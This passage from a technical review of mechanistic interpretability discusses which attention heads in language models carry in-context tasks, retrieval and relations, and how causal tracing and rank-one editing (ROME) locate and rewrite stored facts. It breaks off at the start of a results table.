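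Earlier researchers had treated induction heads as the main source of in-context learning, largely because they measured it differently. Olsson and colleagues (2022) compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more damage in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Using a long text to predict the next word is evidently a different ability from picking up a task from ten examples.

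The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. They are chosen by their causal effect on tasks of this kind, so they should be expected to do well in a causal test on similar tasks, while induction heads are chosen only by their attention patterns. A fairer comparison would also choose the induction heads by a causal test, such as how much each one helps the model repeat a random sequence. Still, the results with exclusion are hard to explain if larger models learn from examples mainly by induction.

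The two kinds of head are also related during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until training ended. Many of them had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had started with high function-vector scores.

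Their preferred explanation is that a model first learns to copy, and some of the copying heads then develop into function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. That is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation, in which a head does both jobs at once and its induction score falls only because its attention is spread over more uses. Accuracy on the example-based tasks started to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before step 16,000, so function-vector heads can't explain the early gains. Suppressing induction heads during training would show whether function-vector heads need them as a starting point.

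### Recognising a task and learning it

The examples in a classification prompt, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", show which words are possible answers and which kind of input gets which word. Pan and colleagues (2023) call using the first piece of information "task recognition" and using the second "task learning". Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, find different heads for each.

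Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $w_y$ the direction that raises the logit of label $y$, and $y^*$ the correct label. The label directions span a small subspace of the residual stream, and $P$ projects a vector onto it. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{TR} = \|P a\|, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{1}{\|P a\|}\;\underset{y' \neq y^*}{\mathrm{mean}}\; a\cdot(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})$$

The recognition score is high if the head writes a lot into the label subspace. The learning score is high if what it writes there favours the correct label over the others.

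As an example with invented numbers, suppose the directions for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length one, and the right answer is "positive". A head that adds 3 along each direction has a recognition score of 4.24 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that adds 1 along "positive" and $-0.5$ along "negative" has a recognition score of 1.12 and a learning score of 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41.

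Yang, Cho and Inoue applied the scores to six models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They report that ablating recognition heads and learning heads damages the two abilities separately. Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning, which is what a random selection would give.

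We would expect this if induction heads copy the labels that followed earlier examples. Copying both "positive" and "negative" narrows the possible answers without choosing between them. Copying may also explain part of the disagreement over how important induction heads are. It helps in a classification task, where the right answer is usually among the earlier ones, but not with antonyms, where the answer is a new word.

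Both scores measure only direct effects. Function-vector heads seem to work partly through later layers, so a search based on these scores could miss some of them.

### Finding task heads without patching

Finding function-vector heads requires a separate patched run for every head and prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, September 2026) replaces this search by comparing a head's output on task prompts with its usual output.

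They first run the model over a large corpus and record how much attention each head pays, on average, from one vocabulary item to another. With these averages they can predict what a head would usually write at a colon. If $\hat z_{\ell j}$ is the prediction for head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the head's deviation on task $t$ is

$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat z_{\ell j}$$

They select the heads with the longest deviation vectors and sum them to get a function vector. After the initial pass over the corpus, the method takes one ordinary run per task prompt and no shuffled examples.

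In GPT-J, the method chose between four and seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues found, and accuracy was about the same on all six tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, only two or three of the ten heads were the same. The table gives the share of 120 held-out queries that Gemma answered correctly without examples, for each way of choosing the heads and each way of building the vector.

| Task | Heads chosen by patching, average outputs | Heads chosen by patching, deviations | Heads chosen by deviation, average outputs | Heads chosen by deviation, deviations |
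|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation into French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Adler and colleagues describe the two selection methods as comparable in accuracy. That is true on GPT-J, but on Gemma the methods differ greatly on some tasks. Heads chosen by deviation fail completely on capitals and currencies, while heads chosen by patching do badly on translation. Subtracting the usual output is a clearer improvement. With heads chosen by patching, it raised average accuracy from 0.38 to 0.58, improving five of the six tasks and leaving the sixth unchanged. This was the best of the four combinations, so the new method may be more useful for refining the vector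 than for choosing the heads.

The antonym results also show that triggering a task with one set of heads proves little, since a mostly different set can work about as well. The heads chosen by patching are mostly in layers 12 to 15, and those chosen by deviation are mostly in layers 6 to 9. The two sets of ten share only two heads, yet with the better vector for each, both produce antonyms about 80% of the time.

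Ranking heads by deviation also misses heads that behave the same way in every context. Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by a related score. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads came near the bottom because their behavior is already predictable from their corpus averages, even though induction heads and the IOI circuit depend on them.

When GPT-2 small was given the function vector for capital cities, it named a capital for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector evidently conveyed that the answer should be a capital, but either it didn't make the model look up the particular country's capital or the model was too small to do so without examples.

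### Function vectors and real task activations

If a function vector is the model's own representation of a task, adding it should do roughly what real examples do. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they used 64 test prompts with shuffled examples, each paired with a prompt that had the same examples intact. They changed the residual stream at the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of a wrong one.

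As a reference, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from the intact prompt, after a chosen block and after every later block. The table gives the gains from other interventions as a fraction of the gain from this replacement.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stream from the intact prompt, after the chosen block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
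| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference between the two prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The function vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when shortened to the length of that difference, and the real activation had almost none either. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at the layer where the vector is added.

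That is right, but the layer Shih and colleagues chose makes the result unsurprising. They intervened after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, while the heads that supplied the vectors are in blocks 16 to 18 and block 13, respectively. Those heads haven't run yet at the point of intervention, so the real activation can't contain what they add to the last token. The natural difference between the prompts would also be small there. The reference effect, however, is guaranteed, because replacing the last token's stream after the final block determines the prediction. Patching once, just after the heads, would be more informative. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may build its task state in later blocks.

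Other results in the study give more reason to doubt that a function vector represents the task. To get a strong effect, Shih and colleagues had to multiply the vector by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including the function vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the right one, with effects of 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector had an effect of 0.175. Llama responded much more selectively, with no comparison vector above 0.085. When the researchers kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the vector's effect remained tied to the old ones.

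They also fine-tuned a Qwen model to write down the state of a simple system after each move, and found 16 directions that held one part of the state. Changing the activation in those directions made the model apply the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases. A function vector produced the desired next state in 64.3% of cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length was in those directions. A function vector can thus affect the output in nearly the same way as an edit to the state, while changing the activation differently.

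The main comparison covers only one task per model, so it's too early to say how common this is. But for tasks where function vectors work, patching real head outputs into shuffled prompts is evidence that those heads carry the task. Steering with an enlarged version of their average output is weaker evidence, because a long enough vector can change the answer in some other way.

### Retrieval heads

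Retrieval heads fetch information from a long text. To find them, Wu and colleagues (2025) hid a short passage (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head scored a point if its strongest attention was on a token in the needle and the model then produced that token.

The method of Wu and colleagues finds heads that copy the tokens they attend to, but a model often has to use a passage without repeating those tokens. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who lives in Paris. By the middle layers, earlier heads can have copied information about Yuki into the residual stream at "Tower". A later head may therefore attend to "Tower" and write "Yuki". The method doesn't count this head, because the token it attends to isn't the token the model produces.

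Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what the head writes instead. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much each earlier position $k$ contributes to the logit of the correct token $y$ through a given head:

$$\phi_k = A_{ik}\; w_y\cdot W_O W_V\, x_k$$

Here $i$ is the position at which the model produces the answer. In the paper's example, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is perpendicular to the direction for "Yuki", so $\phi$ is about zero. Another head gives it a weight of 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to the logit. LOCOS therefore ranks the second head above the first, whereas ranking by attention alone would reverse the order.

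Some heads raise the logit of the answer regardless of what the needle contains. LOCOS therefore subtracts the average contribution of the rest of the text, scaled to the length of the needle. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$,

$$S = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_k \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{k\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_k$$

If a 10-token needle contributes 1.3 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 40 in total (invented numbers), the other tokens average 0.2 per 10 tokens, so the score is $1.3 - 0.2 = 1.1$. The final score is the average over the correct answer tokens in many prompts, and each prompt takes only one forward pass.

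The main experiments used NoLiMa, a test whose questions share few or no words with the needle. Gema and colleagues ablated heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. They ablated each head by replacing its query with an average one. The head still copied something, but where it attended no longer depended on the question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 when intact.

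| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Token matching on literal questions (Wu and colleagues' method) | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Moving from token matching on NoLiMa to the attention score with subtraction lowers the result by 0.189, and including the head's output lowers it by a further 0.148. So on this model, more than half of the improvement doesn't depend on the head's output.

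The benefit of including it also varies between models. With 50 heads ablated, LOCOS did much better than the attention score on Qwen3-32B, leaving 0.077 compared with 0.346. The two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention score did more damage, leaving 0.118 compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

LOCOS chooses heads that raise the logit of the answer, so one might object that removing them is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the needle, and find that this does no harm. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle. If many of the lowest-scoring heads do this, the control doesn't answer the objection. Ablating heads that make a large positive contribution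 from outside the needle would answer it.

Tasks that don't require retrieval provide better evidence that the heads retrieve information. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic and on questions about memorised facts stayed close to its original level after the same ablations. The ablations did affect literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less than retrieval on NoLiMa. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads also lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to track an object through a story.

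These results varied more across models. Removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and test. On MuSiQue, removing heads found by token matching did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo, which suggests that these questions also require literal copying.

The ranking of individual heads is less reliable than the selected group as a whole. Activation patching and LOCOS had only two of their top ten heads in common in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the selected heads as a group that collectively supports retrieval.

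### What this leaves open about MLP layers

None of these methods ranks MLP layers alongside heads, so they can't show which have more influence. They do give strong evidence that these functions are concentrated in certain heads. A few heads can be enough, as with the ten in GPT-J, and removing a few dozen can destroy one ability while leaving others nearly intact.

MLP layers may compute much of the information that a head reads from a position. In the Eiffel Tower example, an early MLP layer could add the connection between the tower and Paris to the stream at "Tower", and a later head could then carry it to the end of the prompt. LOCOS would attribute the whole contribution to the head.

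A function vector loses most of its effect when added in late layers, so later components probably have to turn "give the antonym" and "hot" into "cold". Those components could be MLP layers, other heads, or both.

We could test this by adding the function vector while fixing every later MLP layer's last-token output to its value from the unedited run. If the right answer still appeared, the vector would be working through attention or directly on the output. If it didn't, we could then release one MLP layer at a time to see which restored the answer.

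## Heads that carry relations

To continue "hot:" with "cold", a model needs both the word "hot" and the relation "opposite of". Relational information is the link between two items, such as one word being the opposite of another, a city being the capital of a country, or a cup being left of a plate. A head can carry a relation without carrying the item that completes it. For example, the function vector made GPT-2 small name capitals, but mostly the wrong ones.

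A model can store the fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt in its weights, because the fact is the same in any text. It has to compute whether a cup is left of a plate from each new picture. Researchers can therefore look for stored relations by reading a head's weights, but they have to run the model to find heads that handle relations in a scene.

### Reading a relation from a head's weights

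Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe a method called MAPS that needs no prompts. It treats a head as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for source token $s$ and target token $t$ is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of $t$ if it attended only to $s$:

$$M_{st} = w_t \cdot W_O W_V\, e_s$$

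Here $w_t$ is the direction that raises the logit of $t$, and $e_s$ is the embedding of $s$. In five of the six models they tested, Elhelo and Geva first pass $e_s$ through the model's first MLP layer, so part of a mapping they attribute to a head may come from that layer.

To test for a relation $R$, they take a list $D_R$ of pairs such as (Egypt, Cairo). They then count how often the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

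$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\,\big]$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. The best head in Pythia 12B has the right capital in its top ten for 31 of 32 countries, so it scores 0.97.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. This is far above chance, since ten random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would include the right one only 0.02% of the time. Elhelo and Geva also ran the test on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

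By this measure, 31 heads in Pythia 12B map countries to capitals and 30 map them to languages, while none map words to their homophones. The scores vary widely, so many heads seem to carry the same relation to different degrees. MAPS also identified the name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, along with 25 previously unreported heads that do similar things.

The method can start from a head instead of a relation. Elhelo and Geva find the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head enlarges most, list the top five targets for each, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps each period of time to the next longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

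A head's weights show only what it could write. To test whether it does so in practice, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the head's output favoured "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the weight-based and prompt-based scores was 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter.

They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150, at the last token of prompts that require that relation. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten relations they tested in Pythia 12B. The control tasks require other relations.

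| Relation | Intact | Without its heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, without the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
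| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For all ten relations, removing the relation's heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, while removing random heads cut it by at most 13%. Accuracy on the control tasks fell by up to 33%, but the 33% drop was only from 0.03 to 0.02, in the last row. The most serious side effect was on the control tasks for comparatives, where accuracy fell by 29 points.

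This is good evidence that the model needs these heads as a group. It is weaker evidence about any single head, since 150 is a lot of heads to remove at once (Bair and colleagues removed five). The control tasks are also fairly easy to pass, because Elhelo and Geva chose relations that shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads. A model might well use the same heads for closely related tasks, and these controls wouldn't show it.

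MAPS also ignores the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. A head may map Egypt to Cairo and still contribute nothing to a question about Egypt if it never attends to the country's name.

### Function vectors for visual relations

MAPS can't find a head for "left of" because no list of word pairs defines that relation. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) search for heads for relations like this by patching, using the function-vector procedure of Todd and colleagues. They study two models that take both images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each synthetic image has a reference object near the centre, one object above it, one below, one to the left, one to the right, and a sixth elsewhere. The prompt names the reference object, and the model has to name the object in the right relation to it. The model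 has to infer the relation from four worked examples, because the text never states it.

In the corrupted prompts, each of the four examples shows a different relation, so the task is unclear. Fu and colleagues build each vector from ten heads and, unlike Todd and colleagues, choose the heads separately for each relation. They then train the vector on 1,000 images to make the right answer more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed.

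The table gives accuracy on images of ten objects that appeared in none of the earlier steps.

| Model | Four worked examples | Vector from the heads | Same vector after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

Naming one of the five other objects at random would be right 20% of the time, so Qwen3-VL apparently learned little about the intended relation from either the examples or the original vector. The large gain came only with training. Training can move the vector in any direction in the residual stream, so the final vector may have little to do with what the ten heads wrote. The 72.2% result shows that Qwen3-VL can detect the layout of the objects, and that one constant vector is enough to make it use a particular relation. Before crediting the heads with this, we would want to know whether a vector trained from a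 random start does worse.

Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for the four basic relations to get diagonal ones such as "above right". They showed the model one solved example and weighted each vector by the probability it produced for the right answer. For example, if the vectors for "above" and "right" each produce a probability of 0.4 and the other two each produce 0.1 (invented numbers), the mixture is 40% "above", 40% "right" and 10% each of the others. On new images, the mixtures raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 45.1%, compared with 28.7% for four worked examples. This suggests that the vectors can be meaningfully combined. But the "above" vector alone would already rule out everything in the lower half of the picture, so the mixture should also have to beat the best single vector.

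### Matching by object or by relation in Gemma 4

A model can also answer a question about a relation by comparing the objects and ignoring how they relate. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from developmental psychology to check whether models match objects or relations. The model sees two sample images with a made-up name, "XXX", and has to decide whether image A or image B is also an XXX. The samples share a pattern, such as small, large, small. One candidate shows the same pattern with new objects, and the other reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern. Gemma-4-26B chose the candidate with the same pattern 99.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% for E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model in the study.

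To find the heads responsible, Minegishi and colleagues ran Gemma-4-26B on two prompts, one in which the relational match was image A and one in which it was image B. They patched one head's output at a time from the second run into the first, at the position where the model answers, and measured the change in the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Patching most heads had almost no effect. Patching head 12 in layer 28 lowered the difference by 1.02, enough to reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.76. Patching head 11 in layer 12 raised the difference, as would be expected of a head that favours the familiar objects. In five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

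This patch changes which letter is correct, so a head that only carries the finished choice to the output would also get a high score. Layer 28, the second-to-last layer, is where one would expect such a head. Patching between two prompts with different patterns but the same correct letter would separate the two explanations, because patching a head that carries only the letter should then have no effect.

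Ablation points the same way. Minegishi and colleagues zeroed the strongest relational heads and tested the model on 30 trials, each in both orders.

| Heads zeroed | Relational choices, direct answer | Relational choices, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

With the three heads removed, the model chose the relational match exactly half the time. If those heads carried only the relation, the heads that favour familiar objects should then have determined the answer, and the model should have chosen the relational match much less than half the time. A model that always answered "A" would also choose it exactly half the time, since each trial appears in both orders. The result fits a model that can no longer turn its comparison into a letter, but with 60 judgements per condition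 it isn't conclusive.

The recovery with step-by-step reasoning also fits this. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that reasoning in words reaches the answer without relying on these heads. The model needs them to answer immediately, but it can evidently still detect the relation without them.

ARC-AGI-1 provides some evidence that the relational heads do more than pick an answer letter, because its answers are whole grids. The model is given coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. In both Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, zeroing the top three relational heads lowered the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads did. However, the random heads came from anywhere in the network, while two of the three relational heads in each model are in its second-to-last layer. Removing heads so close to the output might disturb almost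 any answer, so random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

### Locating objects and judging how they relate

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the heads that locate objects also compare their positions. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 to draw a box around an object and, separately, to say where it was relative to another, for example behind it or to its left.

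The patching experiment used up to 50 photographs per model, each paired with a copy with one object erased. It patched one head at a time from the original into the copy and measured how much of the lost performance each head restored.

| Model | Heads shared among the top 10 | Heads shared among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 3 |

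Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks rely on largely different heads. The overlaps are small, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two random lists of 10 would share only 0.13 heads on average. The two heads shared by the actual lists of 10 are far more than chance would produce. Two random lists of 50 would share about three, which is what Liu and colleagues found. A few heads may matter for both tasks, and much of the rest of each list may be noise.

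The results for Qwen are also more informative than those for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because Qwen got 96.1% on the relation questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B got 24.8%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

When Liu and colleagues zeroed the heads that mattered most for locating objects, accuracy on relations also fell sharply. So the two tasks aren't necessarily independent just because their rankings share few heads. Judging a relation may depend on heads that help locate the objects, even if patching any one of them restores little of the answer.

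The model doesn't seem to need an object's exact location to identify relations. When Liu and colleagues replaced the image tokens covering the target object with an average, Qwen's accuracy at drawing the box fell by 64.9 points, but its accuracy on relations fell by only 1.3. The surrounding tokens presumably still carried the object's rough location. Blanking a slightly larger area, including some of these tokens, lowered accuracy on relations by 6.4 points.

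### The same relation in different formats

If a head represents "opposite of", its output should be similar whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether it asks for a word or offers four options. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tests this for seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. It uses 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

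They scored the heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the similarities between activations with the similarities one would expect. For each head $h$, they compute the cosine similarity between its outputs $a_h$ on every pair of prompts. They then make a second table that has a 1 for pairs with the same relation and a 0 for all others:

$$S^h_{ij} = \cos\big(a_h(p_i),\, a_h(p_j)\big), \qquad D_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_i \text{ and } p_j \text{ have the same relation}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

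The head's score is the rank correlation between $S^h$ and $D$ over all pairs. A head scores high if its outputs for antonym prompts in English and in multiple-choice format resemble each other more than they resemble its outputs for plural prompts. A head that responds mainly to format scores low, because its outputs for multiple-choice prompts are similar even when the relations differ. Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector, the counterpart of a function vector.

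In two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, the top five heads by similarity and the top five by causal effect had no heads in common. The top 100 lists did overlap, sharing 28 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 39 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 6 and 13 in the two larger models. Two random lists of 100 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten. So the heads with the largest causal effect are not the most invariant, but a head that scores high on one measure is still more likely than average to score high on the other.

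The researchers compared the vectors on prompts with conflicting examples. Each prompt contained three antonym examples and two examples of translation into French, and ended with a new word. Llama-3.1-70B normally continues with the translation. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most for the word "salty" after the researchers added the antonym vector at the layer where it worked best.

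| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French, open | "su" and "dou", up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start its answer with a bracket, as in "(a)". The concept vector led to the same English word each time. Across all relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while those of concept vectors were smaller but steadier.

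Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation already shown in the prompt, while function vectors can introduce one. When heads in Llama-3.1-70B were patched from prompts in one format into prompts in another, the function-vector heads still had the largest effects, and no concept-vector head appeared in the top five for any combination of formats. This is surprising, because function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice prompts. Perhaps the small part they share is enough to restore the task.

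Patching one head at a time could underestimate the effect of the concept-vector heads if several of them must act together. The researchers suggest that these heads may form a backup circuit, or that they detect the relation while other heads act on it. Removing all the concept-vector heads, both alone and together with the function-vector heads, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Minegishi and colleagues applied a version of representational similarity analysis to whole layers, to test whether the residual stream placed the sample images closer to the relational match or to the object match. In Qwen3.5-9B, the samples were closer to the object match in the early layers, but became closer to the relational match about 30% of the way through the network. If Gemma-4-26B is similar, it represents the relation long before layer 28, and its strongest relational head probably reads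 out a comparison that earlier components have made.

### What it means for a head to encode a relation

Saying that a head carries a relation may mean that the head uses the relation to choose which word to attend to. For example, some of the heads that Voita and colleagues studied in translation models attend from a verb to its object. Such a head may pass on only the object's identity, without the grammatical relation.

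Saying that a head carries a relation may mean that the head writes it, but heads can write different things. A MAPS head that turns "Egypt" into "Cairo" writes the second item of the pair. A function-vector head writes something closer to "give the capital", and later components find the city. Both can produce the right answer, but changing the MAPS head would affect particular countries, while changing the function-vector head would affect the whole task.

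A head may also represent the relation the same way across formats. Such a head is a good place for a detector that must work on many kinds of prompt, though the concept-vector results show that it may have little effect on the answer.

Finally, the head may be necessary for the model to use the relation. In Gemma 4, the same three heads were essential when the model replied directly but unnecessary when it reasoned in words first. A claim that a head is necessary should therefore specify the kind of prompt and answer.

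None of these studies runs all four tests on the same heads, and the rankings that have been compared mostly differ at the top. The heads with large patching effects are the better starting point for changing how a model handles a relation, because they can introduce a relation that the prompt doesn't show.

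## Stored facts, MLP layers and the gap between locating and editing

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model needs a head that carries the relation between a building and its city. It also needs the fact itself, which is not in the prompt and must come from the weights. Experiments that trace such facts point largely to MLP layers, and researchers have used the results to choose which weights to edit. But a strong effect in tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

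### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, the denoising form of activation patching. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, for example, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored the original activations one at a time, each at a single token, and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

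The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at only the subject's last token, recovered almost half of the loss.

To see which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best ten MLP layers (centred on layer 17) recovered 6.6 percentage points, while attention layers recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Ten attention layers centred on layer 32 recovered about 8 points, raising the probability to 16.5%.

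On average, the strongest site was a group of attention layers. But if we take the best group of layers for each fact separately, MLP layers had the larger effect, raising the probability to 23.6%, compared with 19.4% for attention layers. Late attention layers also have the usual advantage of late components in denoising.

Another experiment shows that the MLP layers make a separate contribution at the subject. When Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, the restored state lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not cause a similar loss. Low layers therefore seem to encode which building the prompt is about, and the MLP layers after them add the information that leads to "Seattle".

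The last subject token isn't always the decisive one. In a sentence about Windows Media Player, the word "Windows" mattered most. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed the same overall pattern as GPT-2 XL, but the first attention layers at the subject played a larger role.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

If a middle MLP layer supplies the fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP layer's second matrix $W$ turns a vector of neuron activations $k$ into the layer's output $v = Wk$. ROME treats the matrix as a memory in which $k$ is the key for a subject and $v$ is what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

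1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

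The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and changes every row of $W$ by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

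For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $s$ is 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. A subject with $s = 0.05$ gets 5% of the change.

The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact from the CounterFact dataset. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the false answer is more likely than the true one. The third gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more likely.

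| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
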